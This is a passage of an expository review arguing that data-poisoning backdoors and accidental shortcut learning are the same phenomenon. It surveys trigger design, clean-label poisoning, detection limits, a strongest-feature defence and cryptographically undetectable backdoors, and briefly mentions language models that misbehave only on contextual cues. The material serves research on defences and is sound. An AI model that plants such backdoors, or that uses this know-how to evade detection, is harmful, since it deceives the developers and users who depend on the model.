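# Backdoors and accidental shortcuts as one data phenomenon

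## Backdoors, shortcuts and the claim that they are the same

In machine learning, a backdoor is a link between an added mark and a wrong output, which a model learns because an attacker put examples with that mark into its training data. A shortcut is a model's reliance on a misleading cue in data that nobody tampered with. Backdoors have mainly been a subject in computer security, and shortcuts in research on why accurate models fail outside the laboratory. The two fields still have largely separate methods and vocabularies, but several researchers now argue that both are studying the same problem. In both cases, a property of the input has become tied to the wrong output, and the training algorithm does the same arithmetic whether this was deliberate or accidental. If these researchers are right, routine checks that miss accidental cues would also miss planted ones, and methods developed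 against shortcuts might also stop backdoors.

### Two examples

Backdoors and accidental shortcuts both arise in supervised training. A developer collects inputs, such as photographs, and labels each with the answer the model should give. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total loss, which is the sum over all training examples of a number that grows with the distance between the model's output and the label. Because the loss depends only on outputs and labels, a model can reach a low loss by using any property of the input that correlates with the label. After training, the developer measures accuracy on held-back examples, but these usually come from the same collection and contain the same accidental correlations.

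A *feature* is any property an input can have or lack, such as a red square, a hat or a hospital's marker on an X-ray. Its *prevalence* is the share of training examples that contain it.

Suppose a company trains a classifier on 50,000 photographs in ten categories, including some photographs from strangers. One stranger contributes 500 pictures of trucks, cats and other things that aren't horses, 1% of the total, with a small red square stamped in the corner of each and every one labeled "horse". The trained model classifies ordinary photographs about as well as it would have without the tampering, but it classifies a truck with a red square in the corner as "horse".

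The stranger used *data poisoning*, which means deliberately adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. The red square is the *trigger*, a feature whose presence switches the model to a wrong output, and the learned link from the square to "horse" is the *backdoor*. The *poisoning rate* is the prevalence of a planted trigger. The *attack success rate* is the share of test inputs that the trigger switches to the wrong output.

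Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted a backdoor in a classifier of American street signs. The classifier mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the sign had a sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note, but its accuracy on unaltered signs fell by less than 1%. A customer who tested it on held-out photographs would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker runs the whole training process and may even set the parameters by hand. A backdoor set by hand doesn't come from the data and has no counterpart among shortcuts, so the comparison covers only backdoors that models learn from poisoned examples.

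The horse attack is *dirty-label poisoning*, in which the altered examples carry wrong labels. Anyone who looks through the dataset may find a truck labeled "horse". In *clean-label poisoning*, the labels look correct. The attacker stamps the square on pictures of horses and leaves their labels unchanged, so the square still appears with the label "horse" every time. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) points out that a person could inspect both the images and the labels of such a dataset without becoming suspicious.

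A survey by Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, covers dirty-label and clean-label attacks with one definition. With probability *p* a training example is clean. Otherwise it has the form (*T*(*x*, *z*), *y*ₜ), where *T* inserts the trigger *z* into the input *x* and *y*ₜ is the attacker's target label. In a dirty-label attack *x* comes from the whole range of inputs, and in a clean-label attack it comes only from inputs that truly belong to the target class. The attacker wants both high accuracy on inputs without the trigger and a high attack success rate on inputs from the other classes. Manoj and Blum add the condition that the trigger doesn't change the correct label, so a model is wrong if it labels a truck with a red square on it as anything but a truck. Formally, *h*\*(*patch*(*x*)) = *h*\*(*x*), where *h*\* is the correct labelling and *patch*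 is the operation that adds the trigger.

The standard example of a shortcut comes from a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They put 95% of the waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) on an ocean or a lake and 5% in a forest, and did the reverse with the landbirds. The model's task is to tell the two types of bird apart, and it can usually do this from the background alone, even though the correct label depends only on the bird.

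Their other image dataset, CelebA, consists of photographs of celebrities and did not require cutting and pasting images together. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and few of the men are blond. The table gives the training counts for both datasets from *Mind the GAP* (2024), with percentages calculated from those counts.

| Dataset | Label | Feature | Training images | Share of that label |
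|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land background | 3,498 | 95% |
| Waterbirds | landbird | water background | 184 | 5% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | water background | 1,057 | 95% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | land background | 56 | 5% |
| CelebA | not blond | woman | 71,629 | 52% |
| CelebA | not blond | man | 66,874 | 48% |
| CelebA | blond | woman | 22,880 | 94% |
| CelebA | blond | man | 1,387 | 6% |

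A *spurious correlation* is an association between a feature and a label that does not hold where people use the model. A model that relies on one has a *shortcut*. *Minority groups* are combinations of label and feature that are rare in the training data, such as the 56 waterbirds on land and the 1,387 blond men. *Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on each dataset. On Waterbirds, average test accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group test accuracy was 60.0%. On CelebA, they were 94.8% and 41.1%. The same networks were at least 99.9% accurate on the training images in every group. They had fitted the exceptions in the training data but often misclassified new ones, a problem that neither training accuracy nor average test accuracy revealed.

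Sagawa and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. Training methods meant to raise worst-group accuracy are called *group robustness methods*. At the usual settings, theirs did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA, because the network already fitted every group in the training set. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, it raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. The method requires a group label for each training image, so someone must already have identified the background, or the person's sex, as relevant.

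A *clean model*, one trained without poisoning, may thus still have shortcuts. Sometimes adding a feature to an input flips a clean model's output, just as adding a red square flips a poisoned model's output. Such a feature is called a *natural trigger*. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies natural triggers in models that process computer code, where a variable name can be a trigger, and describes them as shortcut cues that the models learned from biased data.

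### The claim and its three parts

The claim is that backdoors and shortcuts are the same problem because each is a feature tied to the wrong output. This claim combines three statements, and evidence for one need not support the others.

1. The two look the same in the data. In each, a feature goes with a label more often than the task warrants, and the examples carry no sign of who or what brought this about.
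2. Models learn them the same way. The same training procedure produces both links, from comparable numbers of examples, and favours the same sort of feature.
3. The same controls miss them and the same defences work. A *data-quality control* is a routine check on a dataset for accidental defects, such as wrong labels, gaps, duplicates or imbalance. If such checks pass over natural shortcuts, they should pass over planted triggers too, and a method that removes one should remove the other.

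One formal argument for the likeness between backdoors and shortcuts in the data is that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. Even if this is right, models might still learn a rare, vivid mark much faster than a common, diffuse feature such as a background. A defence might rely on that difference by looking for features whose tie to a label is abnormally strong. It would then flag a red square used as a trigger but not a lake in the background.

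A general account of how models learn covers both backdoors and accidental shortcuts. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that minimising the average loss does not separate spurious features from genuine ones, so a model will tend to use a feature that is closely correlated with the label and easier to learn than the alternatives. A red square is easy to learn, and a stretch of blue water is easier to learn than the shape of a bird's bill. This is a reason to expect similar learning in both cases, but it does not establish how many examples are needed or at what prevalence the effect sets in.

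### Who has made the claim, and how strongly

The claim that backdoors and shortcuts are the same first appeared in passing. In one sentence on related work, Manoj and Blum observe that one can think of backdoor attacks as exploiting spurious features, but none of their theorems depends on this. In shortcut research, *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021) reports a small experiment on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers added a punctuation mark to 10% of the training examples labeled "entailment". The model learned this false link and gave the mark more weight than the shortcuts already in the data. The researchers noted that a model's designer could use such a shortcut as a backdoor.

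He, Xu and colleagues (2023) went much further in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*. They call the earlier link by Manoj and Blum cursory, posit that backdoor poisoning is closely related to spurious correlation, and build a defence for text classifiers on that premise. They compare backdoor triggers to negation words. In the usual datasets for natural language inference, "nobody" and "never" occur so often with the label "contradiction" that models output that label whenever one of these words appears. A nonsense word planted in the training data likewise leads a model to output the label it was paired with.

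*Be Persistent* (2024) makes the boldest version of the claim, that shortcut learning is the root cause of backdoors and two other failures of neural networks. Its evidence is that a technique from topology detected traces of almost all the backdoor attacks tried on one image network, and also worked for the other two failures. This is weak support for a claim about causes, since one technique can detect failures that have different causes.

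*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) gives a definition that covers both phenomena. Let *F* be the set of all features in the data. A task maps input features, *F*ᵢₙₚᵤₜ, to target features, *F*ₜₐᵣ𝑔ₑₜ, which are the labels. Some of the input features, *F*ᵣₑₗₑᵥₐₙₜ, solve the task in the intended way. A function *c*(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ), with values from 0 to 1, measures how strongly two features correlate in the dataset. A correlation between a target and an input feature outside *F*ᵣₑₗₑᵥₐₙₜ is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation.

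Steinmann and colleagues then sort spurious correlations by origin. World-induced correlations exist outside the dataset. Waterbirds, for example, spend more of their time on water than landbirds do. Sampling-induced correlations come from how people gathered the data, as when all the pictures of waterbirds, and none of the landbirds, happen to carry a photographer's signature. Most sampling-induced correlations are accidental, but poisoning introduces them deliberately. The attacker adds an adversarial feature, *f*ₐdᵥ, to the input features, and with it a correlation *c*(*f*ₐdᵥ, *f*ₜₐᵣ𝑔ₑₜ) that does not exist in the world.

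Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion using probabilities. In the poisoned data, the probability of the target label given the trigger is 1, but in deployment the trigger is unrelated to the true label. Any correlation is spurious if it changes in this way between the two settings. They conclude that each field could adapt the other's methods, and note that only a few studies have pursued the idea. They name three, including the defence by He and colleagues.

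Under these definitions a trigger is a spurious feature, but that result depends entirely on which features a person has declared relevant. Steinmann and colleagues acknowledge that if the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would be spurious. Ye and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which a spurious feature must occur with more than one label in the training data, as a water background does. This excludes the red square in the horse example, which occurs with only one label. Steinmann and colleagues object that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious, and as a matter of language they are probably right. But the narrower definition still matters for the question about defences, because group robustness methods work by improving a model on minority groups, and in the horse dataset the group "truck,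 with a red square" has no members.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) extends the comparison to language models. It concerns models that behave harmfully only when the prompt contains certain contextual cues, and likens this to a backdoor that a model learns without anyone inserting it.

### Differences to keep in view

Intent is the obvious difference between backdoors and shortcuts, but it is the hardest to find in a dataset. Sagawa and colleagues created the Waterbirds correlation deliberately, by cutting birds out of photos and pasting a fixed percentage onto matching backgrounds. In this respect, the best-known shortcut dataset is closer to a poisoned dataset than to CelebA, where the correlation was not planted. Intent matters over time because an attacker can read about a defence and choose a trigger that evades it. A defence's success against accidental cues is therefore weak evidence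 that it will stop an attacker.

Backdoors and shortcuts can also differ in whether the training labels are wrong. Dirty-label poisoning introduces wrong labels, which a check might find. A shortcut can form without any, and the one in CelebA would still form if every blond man were labelled correctly. Real shortcut datasets do contain some wrong labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three landbird species, including the Western Meadowlark, were labelled as waterbirds in Waterbirds. But those errors did not create the link between background and label. Clean-label poisoning is therefore more like a shortcut, and results from dirty-label attacks, which He and colleagues used to test their defence, apply less directly to shortcuts.

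In the textbook cases, the accidental cue is more than ten times as common as the backdoor trigger. In the table, 26% of the Waterbirds training images have a water background and 42% of the CelebA images show a man, while only 1% of the images in the backdoor example have a red square. This gap is partly due to which examples became famous. He and colleagues poisoned 20% of their training data, and nothing prevents an accidental cue from being rare. Manoj and Blum prove, for a simplified class of models, that a model can learn a backdoor even when the poisoned examples are a vanishing share of the data, provided that there are enough of them in absolute number. If that holds for real networks and for accidental cues, ordinary datasets could contain many rare shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

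Finally, backdoors and shortcuts differ in how the feature gets into the input when the model is in use. An attacker adds a backdoor trigger deliberately, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign. Shortcut features appear by chance, as when a duck stands in a bamboo forest, and the resulting errors affect whoever happens to submit the unusual picture. This difference also affects what testing can find. Held-back photographs from the same source will include a few ducks on land, so a developer who counts errors separately for each group can discover the shortcut. The same photographs will normally include no red squares, so they won't reveal a backdoor triggered by one. The distinction is not firm, though. Chen and colleagues describe attackers who search a clean model, or a copy of it, for natural triggers and then add them to inputs on purpose.

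## Formal arguments on whether a planted trigger can be told from a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. They support this with two examples from image classification, then ask which assumption a defender should make.

### The hat and the tennis ball

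Their attacker sees a clean training set and may alter a limited share of the examples, typically about 1%. The attacker chooses which examples to alter and a function that adds the trigger and may also change the label, so the threat model covers both dirty-label and clean-label poisoning. The altered examples replace the originals. As usual, the attacker wants the trigger to work and accuracy on other inputs to stay normal.

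Many defences treat the altered examples as outliers. This approach comes from robust statistics, the study of how to draw conclusions from data when an adversary has chosen some of the points. Suppose someone slips false entries into a list of adult heights. A statistician can tell that a cluster of entries at 260 cm doesn't belong, because heights are known to follow a bell curve around 170 cm, with few people more than 30 cm away from it. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Without one, we can't say how many cats in hats an honest collection should contain.

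They then built such a collection from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They rendered pictures of hats and pasted them onto photographs of cats, keeping the label "cat". Models trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when the researchers added a hat to a picture of something else. Each altered photograph is still correctly labelled, and hats also occur elsewhere in ImageNet. The researchers concede that the pasted hats look only somewhat realistic, but an attacker with better photo editing or an image generator could fix that.

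Their other example needs no tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make models trained on the ordinary ImageNet answer "tennis ball", which is one of the classes. They also cite earlier work on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in which adding antlers to other images made models more likely to answer "deer".

The tennis ball is the less convincing of the two examples. A trigger in the usual sense must leave the correct label unchanged, but a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball does contain a tennis ball, so "tennis ball" is at least a defensible answer. A dog in a hat is still a dog, but in that example the researchers planted the link themselves. The examples show that a planted trigger can be an everyday object and that natural features can push a clean model towards a wrong answer, but they don't prove that no method could tell planted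 triggers from natural features.

### A theorem, and what it leaves out

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on backdoor detection. In its setting, a coin toss decides whether a training set is clean or contains a share of examples from a second, backdoored distribution, and a detector has to determine which. The detector gets the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data, which is more than any real defender has. The paper also requires the clean and backdoored distributions to overlap very little. Even so, if the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is some clean distribution and some attack against which it does no better than guessing.

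Because the number of possible digital images is finite, the theorem gives a minimum size for the training set, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible examples. A universal detector would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images to keep the error rate at 10% on data like CIFAR-10, whose actual training set has 50,000. The minimum is small enough to meet in practice only for tiny tables, such as the Iris dataset of flower measurements, where it is about ten.

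An extreme case helps explain the square root. An attacker could pick a random one-thousandth of all possible ordinary images and draw the altered examples only from those. Each altered example would look ordinary. The only clue would be a slightly higher chance of repeated images, but there are so many possible images that nobody will ever see a repeat.

But this attacker would also teach the model nothing harmful. The theorem sets conditions on the data but not on what the model learns from them, so its worst cases include attacks that don't work. Pichler and colleagues do give a small example of an attack that works, using 150 points on a plane and a detector that examines them along a single direction. The attacker, who knows the direction, moves half the points and reverses their labels so that nothing changes along it. The classifier's boundary shifts, but the detector's test shows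 nothing unusual (*p* = 0.24). This order is essential to the result, because the attacker chooses after seeing the detector. The researchers say explicitly that detection can succeed in specific scenarios. Their result rules out a detector that works against every attack, but not one that works against most attacks people would actually mount.

### What existing defences assume

Khaddaj and colleagues find four kinds of assumption in the defences that researchers had already proposed, and a way for each to fail.

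Some defences assume that a neural network represents altered and clean examples differently. The network turns each input into a long list of numbers before it produces an answer, and these defences look for examples whose numbers are unusual for their class. An attacker who knows this can design altered examples whose numbers resemble those of clean ones.

Other defences assume the trigger has a certain form, for example that it changes the image only slightly. The hat does not fit this assumption because it is large, yet it is still hard to recognise as a trigger.

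A third approach looks at how the altered examples affect the model, and assumes that they don't help it on clean ones. A defence by Jin and colleagues relies on this assumption. The defence can fail against clean-label poisoning, because a stamped picture of a horse is still a picture of a horse and may well help the model recognise other horses.

The last assumption is that the features a model needs all occur in more clean examples than the attacker can alter. If so, a developer can ignore rare features. Levine and Feizi, for example, train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. This guarantees that thirty altered examples can corrupt at most thirty votes, whatever the trigger looks like.

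Khaddaj and colleagues, citing Vitaly Feldman's 2019 paper on learning and memorisation, say that many features important for accuracy on new inputs occur in only a few training examples. A training set might hold six pictures of a hairless breed of cat. A model that ignores any feature that appears in only six training examples will be safe from an attacker with six pictures, but it will also misclassify hairless cats. This is why the voting method can certify a model against only a limited number of altered examples before accuracy suffers. Rarity is also an unreliable sign of tampering, because useful features can be as rare as planted ones.

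### Measuring the strength of a feature

Since every defence needs an assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They make this precise using support and margin. The *support* of a feature is the set of training examples that have it. The *margin* on an example is the model's score for that example's label minus its highest score for any other label, so a positive margin means that the model outputs the example's label. For a dirty-label example, this label is the one the attacker assigned.

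The *output function* *g*(*k*) is the average margin on examples with the feature, over models whose training data contained exactly *k* other examples with it. The *strength* of the feature is the gain from adding one more:

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

A feature's strength is the slope of the average margin as the number of training images with that feature grows. In an invented example, trucks stamped with a red square are labeled "horse", and their average margin is −6 with no stamped images in the training data, −1.0 with 20 and −0.7 with 21. The strength at 20 is then 0.3. If the margin is 5 with both 400 and 401 stamped images, the strength at 400 is zero, even though the model now calls almost every stamped truck a horse. The model has already learned the link completely, so another stamped image doesn't raise the margin. Natural features differ in strength too. Khaddaj and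 colleagues expect a few pictures of a rare dog breed to raise accuracy on that breed quickly, while extra pictures with sky or grass should change little.

To estimate these quantities, they stamped a small red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled those images as a single class. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. For a given image, they averaged the margin over the models trained on exactly *k* stamped images but not on the image itself. The margin rose steadily with *k* on stamped images and stayed flat on clean ones. A random half of a set with 500 stamped images almost always contains between 215 and 285 of them, so the estimate covers the slope in that range and gives little information about the effect of the first few dozen.

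The formal assumption is that when each model trains on half the data, the trigger's strength at *p*/2 exceeds, by some amount δ, that of every other feature with the same number of examples, *p*. The researchers justify this by the success of the attack. Before the poisoning, models do badly on stamped images by the attacker's standard, so *g*(0) is low. Afterwards they do well, so *g*(*p*) is high, and the curve must be steep somewhere in between. This doesn't guarantee that the curve is steep at *p*/2, where the method measures the trigger's strength.

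*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers some independent support for conspicuous triggers. In its simplified model of a neuron, training on poisoned examples creates a detector for the trigger. When the neuron learns its own features, the detector's contribution to the margin grows with the fourth power of how far the trigger shifts the input, rather than the square, as in a purely linear model. Doubling the shift multiplies the contribution by sixteen instead of four, and the contribution shrinks just as quickly as the trigger gets fainter.

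### Finding the strongest feature

A defender can't list every possible feature and measure each one. Khaddaj and colleagues avoid the need to do so by using datamodels, which predict a model's margin on one example by adding up a weight for every other example in the training data. Each weight measures how much the presence of that other example helps. The researchers prove that a feature's strength is approximately the average weight that examples with the feature have for one another, minus the average weight that all other examples have for them. The error in this approximation depends on how accurate the datamodels are.

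Finding the strongest feature then means finding the group of training examples that help one another most, which doesn't require knowing what the feature looks like. The paper's guarantee is that if δ is large enough compared with the datamodels' error, the best group of size *p* consists of exactly the altered examples.

In practice the defender doesn't know *p*, and the exact search is too slow, so the researchers try ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120. For each size they start from 1,000 random groups and keep swapping examples in and out as long as the total improves. An example scores highly if it often ends up in the final groups, with smaller groups counting for more. They remove the highest-scoring 10% of the training set and train a new model on the rest. The guarantee for the exact search doesn't extend to this approximation.

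The tests of the method covered eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The triggers were small marks, such as a single black pixel or a black square three pixels wide, or combinations of three marks. Two of the clean-label attacks first perturbed the images, which makes the ordinary content harder to learn from and the trigger more useful to the model. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Experiment | Attack | Poisoning rate | No defence | Jin and colleagues' defence | Removing the strongest feature |
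|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dirty-label | 1.5% | 87.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | dirty-label | 5% | 96.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | dirty-label | 1.5% | 50.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | dirty-label | 5% | 99.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 5 | clean-label, perturbed | 1.5% | 15.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 6 | clean-label, perturbed | 5% | 58.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 7 | clean-label, unperturbed | 5% | 26.1 | 9.9 | 3.6 |
| 8 | clean-label, unperturbed | 10% | 50.6 | 26.1 | 3.4 |

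The new method brought every attack's success rate below 4%. Jin and colleagues' defence did slightly better in the first six experiments but much worse in the last two, where the altered images are otherwise unperturbed pictures of the right class and its assumption is least plausible. The new method reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, while theirs reduced it by less than one point. The new method also needs a lot of computation. For each experiment, the researchers trained 100,000 models, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors.

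Experiment 2 went wrong at first. At a poisoning rate of 5% there are 2,500 altered images, and a random half of the data contains about 1,250. With that many, the models had already learned the link completely, so the measured strength was close to zero. The researchers rate how well strength picks out the altered images on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Experiment 2 scored 60.9, compared with 97 or more in the other seven experiments. When they trained the models on 30% of the data instead, the score rose to 99.3. They found the cause by looking at the trigger's strength on images they knew to be altered, which a real defender couldn't do.

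The results are also better evidence of removal than of detection. In experiment 1 the attacker altered 750 images and the defence deleted 5,000, so at least 4,250 of the deleted images were unaltered. The method would delete a tenth of a clean dataset too. Pichler and colleagues criticise defence research more generally for testing almost all defences only on backdoored models and not reporting how often they raise a false alarm.

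### When a natural feature is stronger than the trigger

The algorithm has no information about who put a feature into the data. If a natural shortcut is stronger than the trigger, the examples with the shortcut get the highest scores, and the altered examples may stay in the training set. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this but reply that the stronger feature would itself make a more effective trigger, so a defence has no reason to prefer removing the planted one. Their reply has some merit, since an attacker who only wants to cause errors can use whichever feature works.

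The reply is inadequate, however, because the strongest feature may be a good one, like the rare dog breed that the researchers themselves give as an example. Nobody can use a breed as a trigger, because a picture of a truck with that breed pasted over it is no longer simply a picture of a truck. Deleting pictures of the breed would remove the kind of rare but useful feature that Feldman's point concerns.

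A trigger can also be effective when its measured strength is low. In experiment 2, the trigger had almost no strength at the point where the method first measured it, yet the attack succeeded 96% of the time. A feature that is stronger than the trigger is therefore not always more dangerous. An attacker who knew what fraction of the data the defender trains on might even hide a trigger by planting more copies of it, although the researchers didn't try this.

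Deletion is a poor remedy for a common shortcut, because deleting every Waterbirds image with a water background would remove nearly all the waterbirds. None of the eight experiments included a known natural shortcut that competed with the trigger, and none used the hat. The paper argues that triggers resemble natural features, but its evidence that the algorithm works comes from rather different triggers.

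### Room for a backdoor

Manoj and Blum instead ask when a model can hold a backdoor without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a classifier receives three numbers, adds them up with learned weights and answers "horse" if the total is positive. In ordinary data, the first number lies between −1 and 1 and determines the correct answer. The third is always zero, so training could leave its weight at any value without affecting the answers. An attacker then adds examples that aren't horses, sets their third number to 10 and labels them "horse". A weight of 0.2 on the third number fits these examples because it adds 2 to their total, and every ordinary input gets the same answer as before.

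*Memorisation capacity* measures this spare room. Let *h*\* be the correct classifier and 𝓗 the set of classifiers that the training procedure can choose from. 𝓗 can memorise *k* separate, irrelevant sets of inputs if, for every way of giving each set one of the two labels, some classifier in 𝓗 outputs those labels on the sets and still agrees with *h*\* on ordinary data with probability 1. The capacity is the largest such *k*. It is at least *d* − *s* for linear classifiers with *d* inputs when the data vary in only *s* directions and the attacker may add any fixed pattern.

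Two theorems connect this capacity with backdoors, for a learner that picks a classifier with the lowest training error. If the capacity is at least 1 for the sets that the attacker's possible triggers produce, a successful attack exists. It needs on the order of (VC(𝓗) + log(1/δ))/ε poisoned examples, where ε is the permitted failure rate of the trigger, δ is the chance that the attack as a whole fails, and VC(𝓗) is a standard measure of how flexible the classifiers are. If the capacity is zero, no attack of this kind can succeed. A capacity of *k* allows *k* different triggers at once.

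A linear classifier has zero capacity when ordinary inputs fill a convex region without gaps, because tilting its boundary would misclassify some of them. A more flexible classifier may still have capacity in that case. If the correct label switches between two values *s* times along a line and the classifier can switch up to *d* times, it can use each spare pair of switches to change the label on an interval too narrow for ordinary data to hit. In very high-dimensional linear problems, a random direction works as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about where the data lie.

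These theorems explain why large models can so easily learn a backdoor, and the same spare capacity could presumably hold an accidental link. They give less support to the idea that backdoors and accidental links look alike. The triggers in the theorems lie where ordinary data never fall, and the poisoned examples all have wrong labels. A red square fits that description, but a hat doesn't, because hats appear in ordinary photographs. Manoj and Blum also distinguish spare capacity from the memorisation of rare but useful examples, because they count only capacity beyond what the task requires.

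### Facts that break the tie

An impossibility result for a defender who assumes nothing has limited practical relevance, because real defenders usually know something. The simplest example is knowing that the poisoned examples have wrong labels, and Manoj and Blum prove a theorem that depends on this. They assume that the learner knows every possible trigger and trains the model to give the right answer whichever one is present. In a poisoned dataset, a truck labelled "truck" must still be classified as a truck when the learner stamps a trigger on it, but the attacker's stamped trucks are labelled "horse". With enough altered examples, no classifier can satisfy both requirements, so the training loss stays high and the learner can reject the dataset. If the loss is low, the resulting classifier is robust to the triggers on the list. In a trial on handwritten digits, the loss rose with the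 poisoning rate, as predicted.

A person without a list of triggers can still check labels by hand. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a random sample of 500 images will contain about five altered ones. Datasets that nobody has poisoned also have wrong labels, so the errors alone prove little, but five errors that all involve the same red square would be hard to explain as accidents. This check is useless against the cats in hats, since all the labels are right.

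The formal results ignore provenance, the record of where each example came from, which could also help identify a trigger. In the horse example, all 500 altered pictures came from one contributor, so a developer who kept that record could check whether the square goes with "horse" in anyone else's pictures. The same check would expose some accidental cues, such as a signature that one photographer puts on every image. It distinguishes features with one source from features with many, which is only indirect evidence of whether a feature was planted maliciously. An attacker with many accounts could evade the check.

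A trusted clean sample comes closest to separating planted features from natural ones. If hats go with the label "cat" in a downloaded dataset but not in a sample the developer collected from the same kind of source, something has happened to the downloaded data. Tennis balls go with the label "tennis ball" in both, so the comparison would rightly not flag them. But it can't show whether a natural link is harmful, and a person or algorithm first has to choose hats as a feature to compare. In the worst case a clean sample doesn't help at all, because the theorem of Pichler and colleagues holds even for a detector that knows the clean distribution exactly. They also prove that a clean sample does help if the possible distributions are regular enough for an algorithm to learn from samples which data don't belong. With enough clean data, a detector can then perform arbitrarily close to one that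 knows both the clean and the backdoored distribution.

### Backdoors made by whoever trains the model

The arguments so far concern backdoors that a model learns from examples. Someone who controls the training can also build one without changing the data, as with the hand-set backdoors already excluded from the comparison with shortcuts. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company adds a digital signature check to the model. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can verify one. The model treats some low-order digits of each application as a signature of the rest, and changes its decision if the signature is valid. A customer who pays the company learns which digits to enter. Under standard cryptographic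 assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one application on which the altered model and the original differ.

Their other main construction gives a stronger guarantee for a simple type of network whose first layer is random. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from one trained honestly, even with full access to its parameters and training data.

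Goldwasser and colleagues list four differences between such backdoors and *adversarial examples*, the slightly altered inputs that fool many ordinary models. A trainer can insert a backdoor even where the honest procedure would produce a model with no adversarial examples. Using the backdoor requires a secret key, whereas anyone may find a natural weakness. The backdoor can survive a check that the trainer followed the prescribed procedure, because the trainer can plant it through the choice of random numbers alone. It also works with much smaller changes to the input. However, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, in one of the random-layer constructions, an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

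Bogdanov and colleagues present a construction without that weakness, for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed table of random numbers that compresses the input. The trainer picks a secret pattern **z** of plus and minus ones, then draws each row of the table so that multiplying its entries by the matching entries of **z** and adding the results gives nearly zero. For **z** = (1, −1, 1, 1), the row (0.7, 1.2, 0.9, −0.4) works, since 0.7 − 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 0. Adding **z** to any input then leaves the first layer's output, and therefore the final output, almost unchanged. When the compression is strong, the table is statistically so close to one drawn without a secret pattern that no test could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power.

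Honestly trained networks also contain pairs of distant inputs that receive unusually similar outputs, but finding one is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The difference between the planted weakness and the natural one is therefore what the trainer knows, which can't be determined by inspecting the model. Unlike a trigger, the planted weakness doesn't tie a feature to a wrong label.

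How hard a backdoor is to find also depends on which functions the model can compute. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies attackers whose method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If computing power is unlimited, defence is exactly as hard as learning. Under realistic limits on computing power, defence is easier than learning, but it becomes impossible when the functions are rich enough for their workings to be hidden.

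Backdoors learned from data seem to be easier to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning would not produce an undetectable backdoor, because existing defences already detect its traces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proves this for functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Under four assumptions about the defender's capacity, the attacker's test for the trigger and the available observations, a defender can reconstruct that test in a feasible amount of time.

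## Controlled experiments on how few examples teach a false link

Manoj and Blum's theorem on how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs applies only to simplified classifiers and wrongly labelled examples. Accidental cues usually come with correct labels, so the comparison between backdoors and shortcuts depends on how many correctly labelled examples a real network needs to link a feature to a class.

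### A pattern on a few correctly labelled images

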